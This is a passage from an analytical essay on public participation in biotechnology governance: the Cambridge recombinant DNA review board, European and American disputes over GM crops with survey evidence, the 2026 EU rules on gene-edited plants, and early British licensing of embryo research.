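Harvard wanted to turn two rooms into a P3 laboratory, with limited access and air locks. P3 was the third of four levels of physical containment under the NIH guidelines. According to *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025), the molecular biologist Mark Ptashne initiated the plan and the NIH was providing $500,000. The university gave the public little chance to learn of the plan. In February 1976 it announced a meeting, which few people attended, in the classified advertisements of a local newspaper. The notice referred to renovating space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but, as *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) points out, did not mention recombinant DNA.

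The opposition began among Harvard's biologists. Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors to the building might become infected, and a colleague said he would move his offices if the laboratory went ahead. Worried scientists invited city councillor Barbara Ackermann to observe the university's internal review. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly newspaper, ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard", and a secretary to Mayor Alfred Vellucci saw it.

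Vellucci had been fighting Harvard for years, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. Leber thinks he probably took up the laboratory issue to raise his popularity. But he could also have been sincere. His supporters in industrial East Cambridge had long resented other people deciding where to put hazardous workplaces, and he suspected his father had died of a disease caught at work.

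### The hearings and the pause

The first hearing took place on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, Vellucci opened it by saying that nobody had "a monopoly on the interests at stake". In MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, a film of the hearing, he tells the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople. Ptashne said in his opening statement that the risk of creating a dangerous organism was "purely hypothetical". After the opening statements, Vellucci asked why nobody had written to the city about the experiments, whether everyone present had *E. coli* in their bodies, and whether the scientists could guarantee zero risk.

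David Clem, a councillor, thought Ptashne contradicted himself by claiming to know enough to rule out a hazard while saying he needed the experiments to find out how the genes of higher organisms worked.

Among the opposing scientists, Hubbard argued that containment could not hold bacteria that live in people, because laboratory workers would carry them out on their clothes and skin and in their throats. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist active in Science for the People, objected that the NIH was both funding the research and regulating it, which he compared to letting the tobacco industry write tobacco safety rules. The comparison was unfair in that the NIH had nothing to sell, but it did have a conflict of interest. Maxine Singer, the NIH scientist who defended the guidelines at the hearing, conceded part of King's point the following year. In a talk that appears in the U.S. House Committee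 on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), she said that a principal sponsor of research was not the right agency to enforce the rules on privately funded work.

Vellucci proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant DNA experiments. On 7 July the council instead voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium only on work at P3 and P4, the two strictest containment levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, a report from that year. Harvard and MIT agreed to comply. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, then by another 30 days, rejecting Vellucci's request for 90. Some later accounts wrongly describe the moratorium as a ban on all recombinant DNA research.

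### Choosing the board and hearing the evidence

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. He approached residents from different walks of life and different parts of the city. In his letter of 6 August, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had rejected two obvious alternatives. He thought a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would split into camps, each trying to sway the neutral members. He decided against a panel of biologists because scientists were themselves divided and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. He also mentioned the problem of letting scientists control experiments in which they had an interest.

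His list had nine names, with the city's health commissioner as chairman. The others were a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a former councillor, a member of a neighbourhood committee, a physician and Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, who later wrote *Genetic Alchemy*. By January the former mayor, Daniel Hayes, was chairing a board of eight.

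The members knew somewhat more about the subject than the board's admirers suggest. The physician specialized in infectious disease, the expertise that Ephraim Anderson had found scarce at Asilomar. Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People, so Krimsky may not have been neutral when he joined. However, none of the members was waiting for permission to do recombinant DNA research in a laboratory of their own.

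Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research in Cambridge could harm public health in the city. Members had to review the NIH guidelines, the containment methods, the arrangements for checking compliance and the plans for accidents such as fires. They could request laboratory designs and reports from the universities' own biohazard committees, take questions from residents and, with his approval, hire scientific consultants. The board could advise the health commissioner, but the council kept the power to decide by vote.

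The members started with the guidelines and a lot of material from both sides. They then met twice a week for about four months and, according to Cambridge Day, ran themselves like a jury. Harvard and MIT scientists explained their proposed experiments, critics replied, and the board questioned both. It also held public debates over competing safety rules. Scheffler reports that the members wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". They can't have applied that standard literally, since *One city's concern*, a press report of February 1977, describes them as finding that nobody properly knew the risks or the benefits.

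On 5 January 1977 the board unanimously recommended to the council that the research go ahead under conditions. King had expected the opposite. In a recording included in a Distillations podcast, he says he is convinced that people who understood the dangers would say "No." Cambridge Day attributes the result to the available evidence and to the research supporters' more polished case. Being persuaded by evidence is a good reason to trust a lay board, but the influence of a polished case is worrying because universities can usually afford the better presentation.

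### What the residents added

On 7 February the council turned the recommendations into law. Even Vellucci voted for the ordinance after his own proposal for a ban failed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

| | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Laboratories with NIH grants | Laboratories anywhere in the city |
| P4 experiments | Allowed under the strictest containment | Banned |
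| Oversight | A biohazards committee in each institution | The same committees, with a city Biohazards Committee above them |
| Legal force | Loss of funding | City public health law |

The city also required safety training and health monitoring for laboratory workers, regular inspections, and a place for technicians on each institution's committee. Time's *Doomsday* (1977) called the standards "only slightly more strict" than the federal ones. That is fair for the containment rules, most of which the board adopted from the NIH, but the larger changes were in who the rules protected and who could enforce them. The added attention to technicians matched an earlier complaint by Science for the People, whose MIT members had surveyed 150 laboratory workers and students that spring about poor training and the lack of clean places to eat.

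In its report, the board credited its broad membership of laypeople with keeping out the "empathy factor", meaning concern that the universities might lose money or good researchers if the city said no. Even conscientious scientists at Asilomar could hardly have set aside such concerns about their own laboratories.

Singer thought the report "must surely quiet doubts" about the public's ability to handle complex technical issues. Her praise would be stronger evidence if the board had decided against her. David Baltimore, however, complained to MIT's provost that the ordinance forbade research the NIH rules allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now."

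### Compliance, lapse and revival

The researchers obeyed the ordinance but looked for ways around the delay. Harvard biologists borrowed bench space at MIT and Cold Spring Harbor while they waited for their laboratory. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist, did important cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare research centre. By the time Harvard finished the P3 laboratory, the NIH had relaxed its rules so much that nobody used it for P3 work.

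The argument over local authority continued in Congress in 1978. Harvard pressed for uniform federal standards, largely because of its friction with the city, as The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported. Vellucci lobbied that spring to let towns set stricter rules.

Meanwhile the city's own oversight was failing. In 1979 the chair of the Biohazards Committee warned that it had lost too many members to enforce anything. The following year an inquiry from Biogen, a new biotechnology company, revealed that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules. Someone would probably have noticed sooner if residents had been watching closely, so their silence in those years looks more like acquiescence than active approval.

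Biogen planned to grow engineered bacteria in much larger volumes than universities used. It wanted the rules restored because its managers did not want to build a plant under rules that might change. The city called back the review board, which found that many buildings near the site had leaky wooden sewer pipes more than a century old. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste and to accept inspections, health monitoring and fees, but it refused to reapply for its permit every year. The council passed a revised ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against.

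In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. City officials questioned the company closely, and its president sampled water from the sewers, but Biogen's expansion went ahead. When the new plant opened in 1983, Vellucci joked that the firm's treasurer was already on the way to the city offices with the tax payment.

Greater Boston now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology research. Ann Arbor had considered local rules before Cambridge, and Princeton, Berkeley, San Diego and other university towns also held civic reviews. By 2024 some ninety communities around Boston had their own regulations. Most imitators copied Cambridge's ordinance but left out its citizens' board. From the early 1990s the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group, promoted a model ordinance that replaced public hearings with decisions by local health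 boards. Banks and landlords also wanted proof of local approval, because opposition could delay an expensive building.

### Did lay review settle the dispute?

Issues in Science and Technology calls public participation in Cambridge "essential for building trust". The best evidence comes from neighbouring cities that had not held a review. In early 1981 the Genetics Institute, a company that Ptashne had co-founded, tried to open a laboratory in Somerville. About 200 residents came to a meeting, the city refused a permit, and the company gave up. In the Mission Hill district of Boston, hundreds of people came to question the same company's plans. The company moved to Cambridge in 1982. Biogen's managers had earlier reasoned that Cambridge had already been through its dispute, while the towns around it were still unpredictable.

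This comparison weakens two rival explanations. The absence of accidents can't account for the difference by itself, because Somerville and Boston had the same reassuring national safety record. Familiarity with universities can't either, because Mission Hill residents had lived beside Harvard's medical laboratories for years and had become more suspicious, mainly through a long fight over a diesel power station.

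Jobs and taxes are a stronger rival explanation for the end of opposition. Cambridge residents still spoke against Biogen in 1980, almost four years after the board's verdict, but nobody came to oppose its expansion in May 1982. In between, a state limit on property taxes had given cities a reason to court commercial taxpayers, and Biogen had promised work for builders and service staff. The Genetics Institute's chief executive recalled that Vellucci told him privately, "I'm going to roast you", but also said he wanted the company in Cambridge. Somerville faced the same tax limit and still turned the company away, so money was probably not sufficient either. Most plausibly, the review left Cambridge with a law and a habit of negotiation, and economic interest then did much to end opposition.

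Leber is more sceptical. Drawing on a 1979 critique by the communication scholar Rae Goodell, he argues that citizens' committees were already common in Cambridge, that the same scientists dominated the debate after it moved to city hall, and that Harvard and MIT ran a publicity campaign to win it. He adds that historians relied heavily on an MIT archive that put Cambridge at the centre of the national story, and that Krimsky, who wrote an influential history, was a member of the board. These points give good reason to doubt that Cambridge invented a new kind of democracy. The board still seems to have made a difference, because the P4 ban and the city's oversight would be hard to explain without it.

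### A question the scientists had already framed

A more basic objection is that the residents judged only a question that scientists had chosen. The Asilomar organisers had left out weapons and the engineering of humans, the NIH had turned the remaining issues into containment levels, and Sullivan asked the board whether one of those levels was safe. The board wrote that the "philosophical issues" were "beyond the scope of our charge". On this view, the residents served as an extra safety committee, and their approval lent legitimacy to purposes that nobody had asked them about. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, an essay in the magazine of Science for the People, also argued that even technical questions are not neutral and that the experts who answer them have a stake in the answers.

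In reply, Singer agreed that the public should discuss how the knowledge might be used, but in broader settings and with wider participation than laboratory safety required. She also thought that scientists could take responsibility for applications only after they had acquired the knowledge, and called it "a sham" to demand this beforehand.

Scheffler's history suggests that Cambridge did change how the problem was framed. The Asilomar rules treated a laboratory as a sealed space under its scientists' control. The city treated it as part of the neighbourhood, connected to nearby homes by its workers and sewers, and regulated it under the same public health powers it used for other local nuisances. This gave residents a say over where the risk fell and who checked it, but not over the purpose of the research.

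The omitted questions came up again at the hearings on Biogen. The 1977 ordinance dealt with research and contained little about large-scale commercial production. A former member of the review board, speaking as "Mrs. Average Citizen", said that she and her neighbours in East Cambridge were "very, very frightened", and that industry was once again bringing a factory to people who knew nothing about it.

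## Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

Genetically modified (GM) crops contain genes, often from an unrelated species, that researchers inserted using recombinant DNA techniques. Most varieties that farmers began planting widely in the mid-1990s either survived a particular weedkiller or produced their own insecticide. American farmers and shoppers accepted them with little protest. In Europe, activists tore up trial plots, supermarkets removed GM products and governments stopped approving new ones.

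In their 2015 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha trace this conflict to Asilomar, where scientists wrote rules for laboratory accidents and set aside the deliberate release of engineered organisms. They say the scientists also neglected patents, farmers, consumers and food security. They describe the boycotts, the import restrictions and the movement against Monsanto, the American company behind many of the new seeds, as citizens reopening everything that Asilomar had excluded. That could mean only that the protesters argued about subjects the scientists had left out. But the essay also makes a causal claim, that narrowing the questions open to debate is no way to keep trust over the long run. Testing that claim requires looking at places where the framing or the outcome was different.

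### Approval, soya and the European halt

In 1986 the Reagan administration decided to regulate genetic engineering under existing laws, judging products rather than the methods used to make them. Jasanoff and her co-authors see this as Asilomar's framing applied to farming. They add that officials approved the first agricultural releases with little public notice, and that activists had to sue to obtain environmental reviews the law already required.

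In 1990, the European Community instead issued a directive requiring specific approval for every release of a GM organism, even if the resulting plant looked ordinary. European law thus covered deliberate release, the most obvious gap in the Asilomar rules, several years before GM food arrived in large quantities.

In late 1996, American soya that mixed GM and ordinary beans began reaching Europe without labels. Soya was in so many processed foods that shoppers could hardly avoid it. Farmers worldwide planted 4 million acres of GM crops in 1996 and more than 100 million in 2000, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology. By then, over half of the American soybean crop came from GM seed.

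The British dispute intensified in 1998 and 1999. Scientists argued in public about the safety of GM potatoes. The government began farm-scale trials to measure how herbicide-tolerant crops affected wildlife, and protesters tried to destroy the crops. Supermarkets dropped GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

The European Union stopped approving new GM products at about the same time. Some accounts date the halt to 1998, when the last approvals went through, while The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* dates it to 1999, when several governments declared that they would block new approvals. The halt was not imposed by law, and it ended in May 2004, when the European Commission authorised a GM sweetcorn under new rules on labelling and tracing. The United States, Canada and Argentina had challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006, a WTO panel found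 that it had caused undue delay but did not rule on whether GM food was safe.

### What the surveys found

Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues (1999), in *Worlds apart?*, asked why Americans seemed untroubled by a technology that was causing Europeans so much difficulty. They combined 1996 and 1997 surveys of about 16,000 Europeans and 1,000 Americans with an analysis of press coverage and policy from 1984 to 1996. These data predate the supermarket withdrawals and the European halt, so they can describe opinion near the start of the conflict but not how the conflict affected it.

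The Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, covers the later period. At that time it interviewed about 1,000 people in most member states, roughly 16,000 in all. The November 1999 survey found that Europeans had become more opposed to GM food but still supported medical uses of biotechnology. *Biotechnology and the European public*, which reported the results, concluded that people would not accept the perceived risks where they saw no real benefit or had moral objections. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) stressed that attitudes differed considerably between countries.

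For Britain, a longer series is available in MORI's *GM Food*, which gives five polls on support for GM food:

| Date | Sample | Support | Neither | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | 1,003 | 31% | 16% | 50% |
| June 1998 | 950 | 22% | 15% | 58% |
| February 2003 | 2,141 | 14% | 25% | 56% |
| June 2003 | 1,958 | 14% | 33% | 46% |
| July to September 2003 | 1,363 | 13% | 39% | 36% |

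Greenpeace and GeneWatch, both critics of the technology, commissioned the first and second polls respectively. Both polls used slightly different wording from the later three, so small changes between polls are weak evidence of shifts in opinion. Half the public was already opposed in December 1996, when the soya had only just arrived. Support more than halved and never recovered, but by 2003 opposition was falling too, as people moved to the middle.

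### The deficit model and its critics

Many scientists and officials thought such results arose simply because people did not know the technical facts. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, describe this explanation of public disagreement with official positions as the deficit model. If it were right, better science education would end the dispute.

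Its supporters often cited one Eurobarometer question, which asked whether it was true that ordinary tomatoes do not contain genes while genetically modified tomatoes do. In 1999, 35% of Europeans correctly answered that it was false, 35% answered that it was true and 30% did not know. People in industry and government liked to say that 70% of the public believed ordinary tomatoes had no genes, which was double the real figure. Even including everyone who did not know would give only 65%.

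The tomato example comes from *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001), usually called the PABE study. Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University, was already one of the best-known critics of the deficit model. Between September 1998 and October 1999, the team ran 55 focus groups with 432 people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The 11 groups in each country were chosen to differ as much as possible, and included churchgoers, unemployed people, parents of young children, rural residents and people with a scientific education. The researchers also asked officials, companies and campaigners what they thought the public believed, and compared their answers with what the focus groups said.

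The participants knew little about genetics and said so, but their main concerns did not depend on mistakes about it. They asked why anyone needed GM crops, who would benefit, who had decided to develop them, and why nobody had told them before the food was on sale. They also asked whether regulators were strong enough to stand up to large companies, and who would be responsible if something went wrong.

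Participants relied instead on what they already knew, for example that bees fly from field to field and, from their own jobs, that people do not follow rules perfectly. Most often they talked about how institutions had behaved in earlier scandals. They did not demand zero risk, though officials often complained that the public did. They took it for granted that science could not foresee every effect, and became suspicious when they heard experts deny this uncertainty. They wanted labels partly to protect their own health, but also so that they could boycott a product to send its maker a message, and so that food that turned out to be harmful could be traced and withdrawn.

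Most participants were ambivalent and could argue both for and against GM crops. Politicians also tended to miss this ambivalence. The Wilson Quarterly quotes Joschka Fischer, the German foreign minister and a member of the Green Party, saying that Europeans did not want GM food and that "It does not matter what research shows".

The focus groups give good evidence of the range of people's reasons, but not of how common each reason was. The samples were not representative, and the German and Spanish groups each came from a single region. The team also took some of its themes from an earlier British study by the same Lancaster centre, so participants were likely to talk about institutions because the team asked about them. However, the team's main negative finding has independent support. *Genetically Modified Foods* (Smith 2004) reports that detailed analyses repeatedly found remarkably weak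 statistical relationships between people's knowledge of the science and their attitudes to the technology. This makes it hard to argue that ignorance was the main cause of opposition, although information may still change some minds.

Wynne drew a broader conclusion, quoted in Inf'OGM's *Perceptions publiques des OGM* (2002), that the conflict came from the way institutions handled the issue and not from the technology. The study's results make this difficult to accept as a full explanation. Participants in all five countries raised much the same concerns, but the public controversy was intense in Britain and France and fairly quiet in Spain. The groups' views also changed little over the year in which the British and French disputes escalated. If people in Spain had the same doubts about institutions, something else must determine whether such doubts lead to conflict.

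### "GM Nation?"

In 2003 the British government consulted the public before deciding whether to allow commercial planting. An advisory commission had recommended a debate that would "expose, respect and embrace the differences of view" and cover broader questions than safety. The debate, called "GM Nation?", ran from 3 June to 18 July.

In November 2002, before the main debate, the organisers held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people to find out how the public framed the issue. Eight of the workshops consisted of people who had not been active in the dispute. The workshops were supposed to shape the questions and materials for the main debate, which had six national meetings, about 40 regional ones and, by the contractors' estimate, more than 600 local ones, with around 20,000 people attending in all. The organisers received 36,553 completed questionnaires. They also recruited 77 people from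 a cross-section of the population for ten closed groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members kept diaries of what they read and thought in between.

Most of the answers were hostile. BBC News' *GM has a role, supporters insist* (2003) reported that 86% of respondents were unhappy to eat GM food and 2% were happy to eat it. According to *Britain delivers overwhelming verdict*, a press report republished by the campaign site GMWatch, 93% thought the technology was driven more by profit than by the public interest.

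But anyone could attend an open meeting or fill in a questionnaire, and people who already disliked GM crops had the most reason to. To see how much this mattered, Rowe and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, commissioned the last of the MORI polls above, which found 36% opposed and 39% neither for nor against. *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compared equivalent questions from the two sources and confirmed that the open responses were not fully representative. It described public opinion as fragmented, with much ambivalence alongside outright opposition. The PABE researchers had found the same ambivalence four years earlier.

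The 77 recruits began by accepting that the technology might have benefits. According to the press report, they opposed it more as they learned more, which is the opposite of what the deficit model predicts. But the group was very small, and its members chose much of their own reading during a noisy public campaign.

Respondents to the representative poll were much less divided over who should make the rules. Of these, 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate GM food, and 80% wanted regulators separate from industry. Only 19% felt confident that the government regulated it adequately. But 55% agreed that the biotechnology industry should take part in decisions, so most of the public wanted the companies to be independently controlled but not excluded.

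The evaluation was mixed. Participants enjoyed the meetings and mostly thought the organisers ran them fairly. But the steering board listed its objectives only after the evaluators pressed it to, and the evaluators found most of them too vague, too hard to measure or too trivial. Time and money were short, and the debate had only a minor influence on policy. The House of Commons environment committee, in *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), called the debate "an opportunity missed" and blamed the government for setting an absurdly tight deadline. Official reviews of the science and economics came out too late to inform the discussion.

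In March 2004 the government conditionally approved one GM maize and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape, largely on the basis of the farm trials. Bayer, which owned the maize, then abandoned it. "GM Nation?" is a disappointing case for anyone who thinks participation builds legitimacy, but it is also a poor test, because thousands of people contributed to a process that had no power to decide anything. The Cambridge review board, by contrast, had eight members, about four months and a city council ready to turn its advice into law.

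### The labelled tomato paste

A paste made from GM tomatoes sold well in Britain at first. Sainsbury's and Safeway stocked it from February 1996, clearly labelled and cheaper by weight than ordinary tomato paste. Nettleton (1999), writing for the Institute of Food Technologists in the United States, recalls brisk sales. The retailers later withdrew the paste, and by September 1999 Sainsbury's had said it would stop selling GM food altogether.

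Nettleton concluded that the demand for labels was insincere, since campaigners had been given a labelled product and still wanted it withdrawn. This may be true of some campaigners, but shoppers had bought the paste while it was on sale. The paste and the soya came from the same technology and reached the shops in the same year, at a time when half the public told pollsters it opposed such food. Shoppers could see what the paste was, pay less for it or choose the ordinary tin beside it, but they had none of these options with the soya.

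The comparison offers some support for the idea that people cared more about control than about genetic modification, but it is a small test. A product can sell briskly to a minority, and the low price may have increased sales more than the label did. The label also failed to protect the paste once the wider dispute began, so honest disclosure by one seller may achieve little if others do not follow.

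### Did narrow framing cause the backlash?

Much of the evidence supports the descriptive half of Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha's claim. Participants in the PABE groups asked about need, ownership, benefits and responsibility, which were missing from the Asilomar rules and largely missing from later regulation. Commercial control, often presented as a rival explanation, was one of these neglected subjects, so evidence that people resented the companies partly supports the framing account. Mohorčich (2018), in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*, found that adoption suffered because food companies were seen as secretive and aggressive. The companies saw their work as humanitarian and environmentally friendly, so popular opposition largely surprised them.

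The causal half of the argument is weaker, mainly because American regulators used the narrower framing and American shoppers still ate the food. Just Food, summarising a paper by the political scientists Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel, reports that by the end of 1999 some 60% of food in American shops came from biotechnology products, with little evidence of a broad consumer backlash. Europe, whose law covered the deliberate release of GM organisms, had the worse conflict. Marris and colleagues suggest that this legal difference, rather than any difference in public perceptions, was one of the main reasons the two debates diverged. A law that singles out GM organisms gives opponents decisions to contest and ministers to lobby, so the broader legal framing may have made conflict more likely.

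A defender of the framing account could reply that American acceptance was only acquiescence. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale, argues that ordinary Americans have no real opinions on GM food and that surveys asking about their fears of it are not valid. That seems plausible, and some opposition did come later. Californians narrowly rejected a labelling law in 2012, Vermont passed one in 2014, and Congress replaced it with a weaker national requirement in 2016. But this dispute was about labels, came almost two decades after the crops arrived, and did not stop anyone from planting them. Unless defenders of the framing account specify when they expect a backlash, no period of calm can count as evidence against it.

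Mad cow disease, or BSE, explains the timing better. In March 1996 the British government, after years of reassurance, admitted that the disease had probably spread to people through beef. The GM controversy intensified across Europe from the end of that year, and Lynch and Vogel note that the United States had no comparable scandal. The PABE participants often mentioned BSE, but as typical of how institutions behave, not as the moment they lost faith. Their accounts cannot show whether they would have been as suspicious without it. The explanation also has limits, because Germany had the most intense GM debate in the European Union before the scandal broke, and British shoppers bought the tomato paste at the scandal's height.

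The lack of consumer benefits probably mattered too. The first GM crops helped seed companies and farmers, as Issues in Science and Technology's *European Responses to Biotechnology* acknowledges, but left shoppers with only the possible risks. The popularity of the cheap paste fits this explanation. But American consumers benefited no more from the soya than Europeans did, and two-thirds of Europeans told the Eurobarometer that they would not buy GM fruit even if it tasted better.

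Campaign groups and industrial interests help explain why similar doubts had such different effects. *Seeds, food and trade wars*, a comparison of American and European polls, finds some differences in opinion but describes their link to the trade case as tenuous, and suggests that interest groups were the likelier cause. The European biotechnology industry was a weaker counterweight to campaign groups. Lynch and Vogel cite estimates for 1996–97 of 485 biotechnology companies with 39,000 employees in the European Union, against about 1,300 companies with 153,000 employees in the United States. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* also argues that GM crops arrived just as European governments were becoming more cautious about many hazards, for reasons that had little to do with genetic engineering.

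The two decades between the 1975 Asilomar conference and the soya shipments also weaken any claim about Asilomar in particular. Governments and companies had many chances in that time to ask wider questions or to keep GM beans separate, and the scientists' omissions did not bind them.

Neither Europe nor the United States debated whether genetically modified crops were needed and who should own them before the crops came to market. Norway came closer with a 1993 law that requires regulators to weigh social benefit and sustainability, and it has approved almost nothing. Asking these wider questions may lead to a refusal that people regard as legitimate rather than to trust in the technology. On the evidence from Europe and the United States, narrow framing predicts what people will argue about once a conflict starts better than it predicts whether one will start.

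### Gene-edited plants in 2025 and 2026

The New Atlantis' *European and American Views on Genetically Modified Foods* estimates that the United States has about 1.4 times the cropland of the European Union but devotes almost 600 times as much land to GM crops.

European law has nevertheless begun to change for gene-edited plants, which often contain no gene from another species. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that the existing GM rules covered these plants. England, outside the EU since 2020, opened a simpler route to market for them in November 2025. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new EU regulation in December 2025, and the Parliament gave final approval on 17 June 2026 (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026).

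The regulation creates two categories. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once officials have verified them. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the GM rules, which require a risk assessment and authorisation before sale. At the Parliament's request, the first category excludes plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides. Those were the main traits of the crops that caused the original dispute, so legislators seem to have responded to it by excluding what people had objected to most.

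For the simpler plants, Europe has moved towards the American principle of judging the product rather than the process. Opponents still raise older questions about choice and ownership. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) carried a statement accusing the Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) welcomes the technology but also lists patents and organic farming among the unresolved problems.

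The vote shows what legislators now accept, but shoppers may not accept the same things. The large surveys from the original dispute covered an older technology, and most respondents answered when the subject was in the headlines daily. The new rules apply two years after the regulation enters into force, so the first plants under them should reach the market in 2028. Food from the simpler category will not need a GM label, so shoppers will be no more able to identify it than they were to identify the soya in 1996.

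## Licensing of human embryo research in Britain

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means joining an egg and sperm in a laboratory and transferring the resulting embryo to a woman's womb. Researchers could develop the method only by experimenting on human embryos, many of which they then destroyed. British doctors and scientists licensed this work themselves from 1985 to 1991, although the subject looks unpromising for expert self-regulation because anyone who believes that a person exists from fertilisation will see the work as killing. Parliament then turned their system into a law that is still in force. A statutory authority had already been licensing embryo research for most of a decade when British supermarkets began dropping GM food.

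### After the first IVF birth

Lesley Brown gave birth to Louise, the first baby conceived by IVF, in Oldham in July 1978. *How Did We Get Here?*, from the charity the Progress Educational Trust (PET), reports a talk by Peter Braude, an emeritus professor of obstetrics, about what followed. Neither PET nor Braude is neutral, because the charity grew out of the campaign for embryo research and he was one of the campaigners.

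Braude said he could compare the reaction to Louise Brown's birth only with the reaction to He Jiankui's gene-edited twins in 2018. Some of the hostility came from within medicine. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, considered experiments on embryos "unprofessional". Meanwhile the techniques kept advancing, with a birth from a donated egg in 1983 and one from a frozen embryo in 1984.

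The government responded in July 1982 by appointing a committee of inquiry under the moral philosopher Mary Warnock. According to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, ministers asked it to consider the "social, ethical and legal implications" of the science and recommend policies and safeguards. Warnock later recalled that ministers first wanted to know whether to permit IVF at all. The scientists at Asilomar, by contrast, had assumed from the start that their work would resume.

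### The Warnock committee and the 14-day limit

The committee had 16 members, including doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. Only one, the developmental biologist Anne McLaren, did research on embryos. The committee took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*. But it never published this evidence or explained how it had influenced the recommendations. More than thirty years after the inquiry began, *Ethics, embryos and evidence* (Hammond Browning, 2015) was still examining how the committee had reached its conclusions on research.

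The members knew they would never agree on when a person's life begins. *The beginning of becoming a human* recounts that they declined to answer the question because they thought any answer would mix facts with moral judgements. Instead, they asked how it was right to treat an embryo. The majority concluded that an embryo deserved some legal protection, but less than a child or an adult, and that research could therefore continue on embryos up to a fixed age.

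The British Medical Association favoured a limit of 14 days, while the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17, when the nervous system starts to form. The committee chose 14 because of the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears at about that time and marks the future axis of the body. Before it appears, an embryo can still split into twins, and most of its cells will become the placenta and other supporting tissue. It is therefore hard to identify a single individual at that stage.

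This biological argument supports a limit at the primitive streak, but not necessarily a limit in days, since embryos develop at slightly different speeds. Warnock favoured counting days because a legal limit had to be one that people could apply and inspect. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records." The eventual law used both limits and stopped research at whichever came first.

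An American government report had already proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, though the United States never made it law (Baker Institute, 2022).

The Warnock report, published in July 1984, made 63 recommendations. It proposed that a statutory body, rather than the profession itself, license both fertility treatment and embryo research. Three members of the committee opposed all research on embryos and four others opposed creating embryos specially for research, so the committee approved that practice by only nine votes to seven.

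### The attempted ban of 1985

The Royal Society, the British Medical Association and the Church of England welcomed the report. The Catholic Church, anti-abortion groups and many politicians opposed it. Some of the unease came from outside these groups. In a Commons debate that November, the Conservative MP Sir Ian Percival mentioned that the townswomen's guilds, a network of local women's clubs, wanted a moratorium (Hansard, 1984).

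Enoch Powell, by then an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced a bill to make it a crime to possess a human embryo for any purpose except transfer to a patient. The bill would have banned embryo research and required a minister's permission for each IVF treatment. In February 1985 the Commons backed it by 238 votes to 66.

The Medical Research Council (MRC), which distributes public money for medical science, was funding two embryo research programmes that the bill would have outlawed. Braude worked on one of them. With the MRC's support, he gathered scientists and clinicians who wrote briefings for MPs and sat in the corridors of Parliament through the night dealing with amendments. Sympathetic MPs made long speeches until the bill ran out of time. Legislative procedure had similarly protected American scientists from Senator Kennedy's bill.

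### The Voluntary Licensing Authority

The MRC and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists were already preparing their own licensing scheme, and in 1985 they set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority. Dame Mary Donaldson, a former nurse and the first woman to be Lord Mayor of London, chaired it. Other lay members, from outside medicine and research, served alongside doctors and scientists whom the two sponsors nominated. The authority adopted the 14-day limit, visited clinics and laboratories before approving them, and published annual reports listing the approved centres and their research.

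The scheme was cheap, costing £82,000 in 1985–86 and an estimated £79,000 the following year (Hansard (1986)). Much of the money was public. The government had told Parliament that the MRC would fund the scheme from its state grant (Hansard (1985)), and the Royal College later agreed to pay a share. The MRC was therefore sponsoring embryo research while helping to pay for the body that approved it, the same conflict of interest that Jonathan King had criticised at the NIH.

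The authority's licences had no legal force, so it could withdraw its approval from a clinic but could not close the clinic. The MRC could refuse grants to a laboratory that ignored the authority, and colleagues could disapprove, but a private clinic that needed no grant could carry on. In 1987 the authority clashed with Ian Craft, who ran a large private IVF unit in London, over its limit on how many eggs or embryos doctors should place in one patient.

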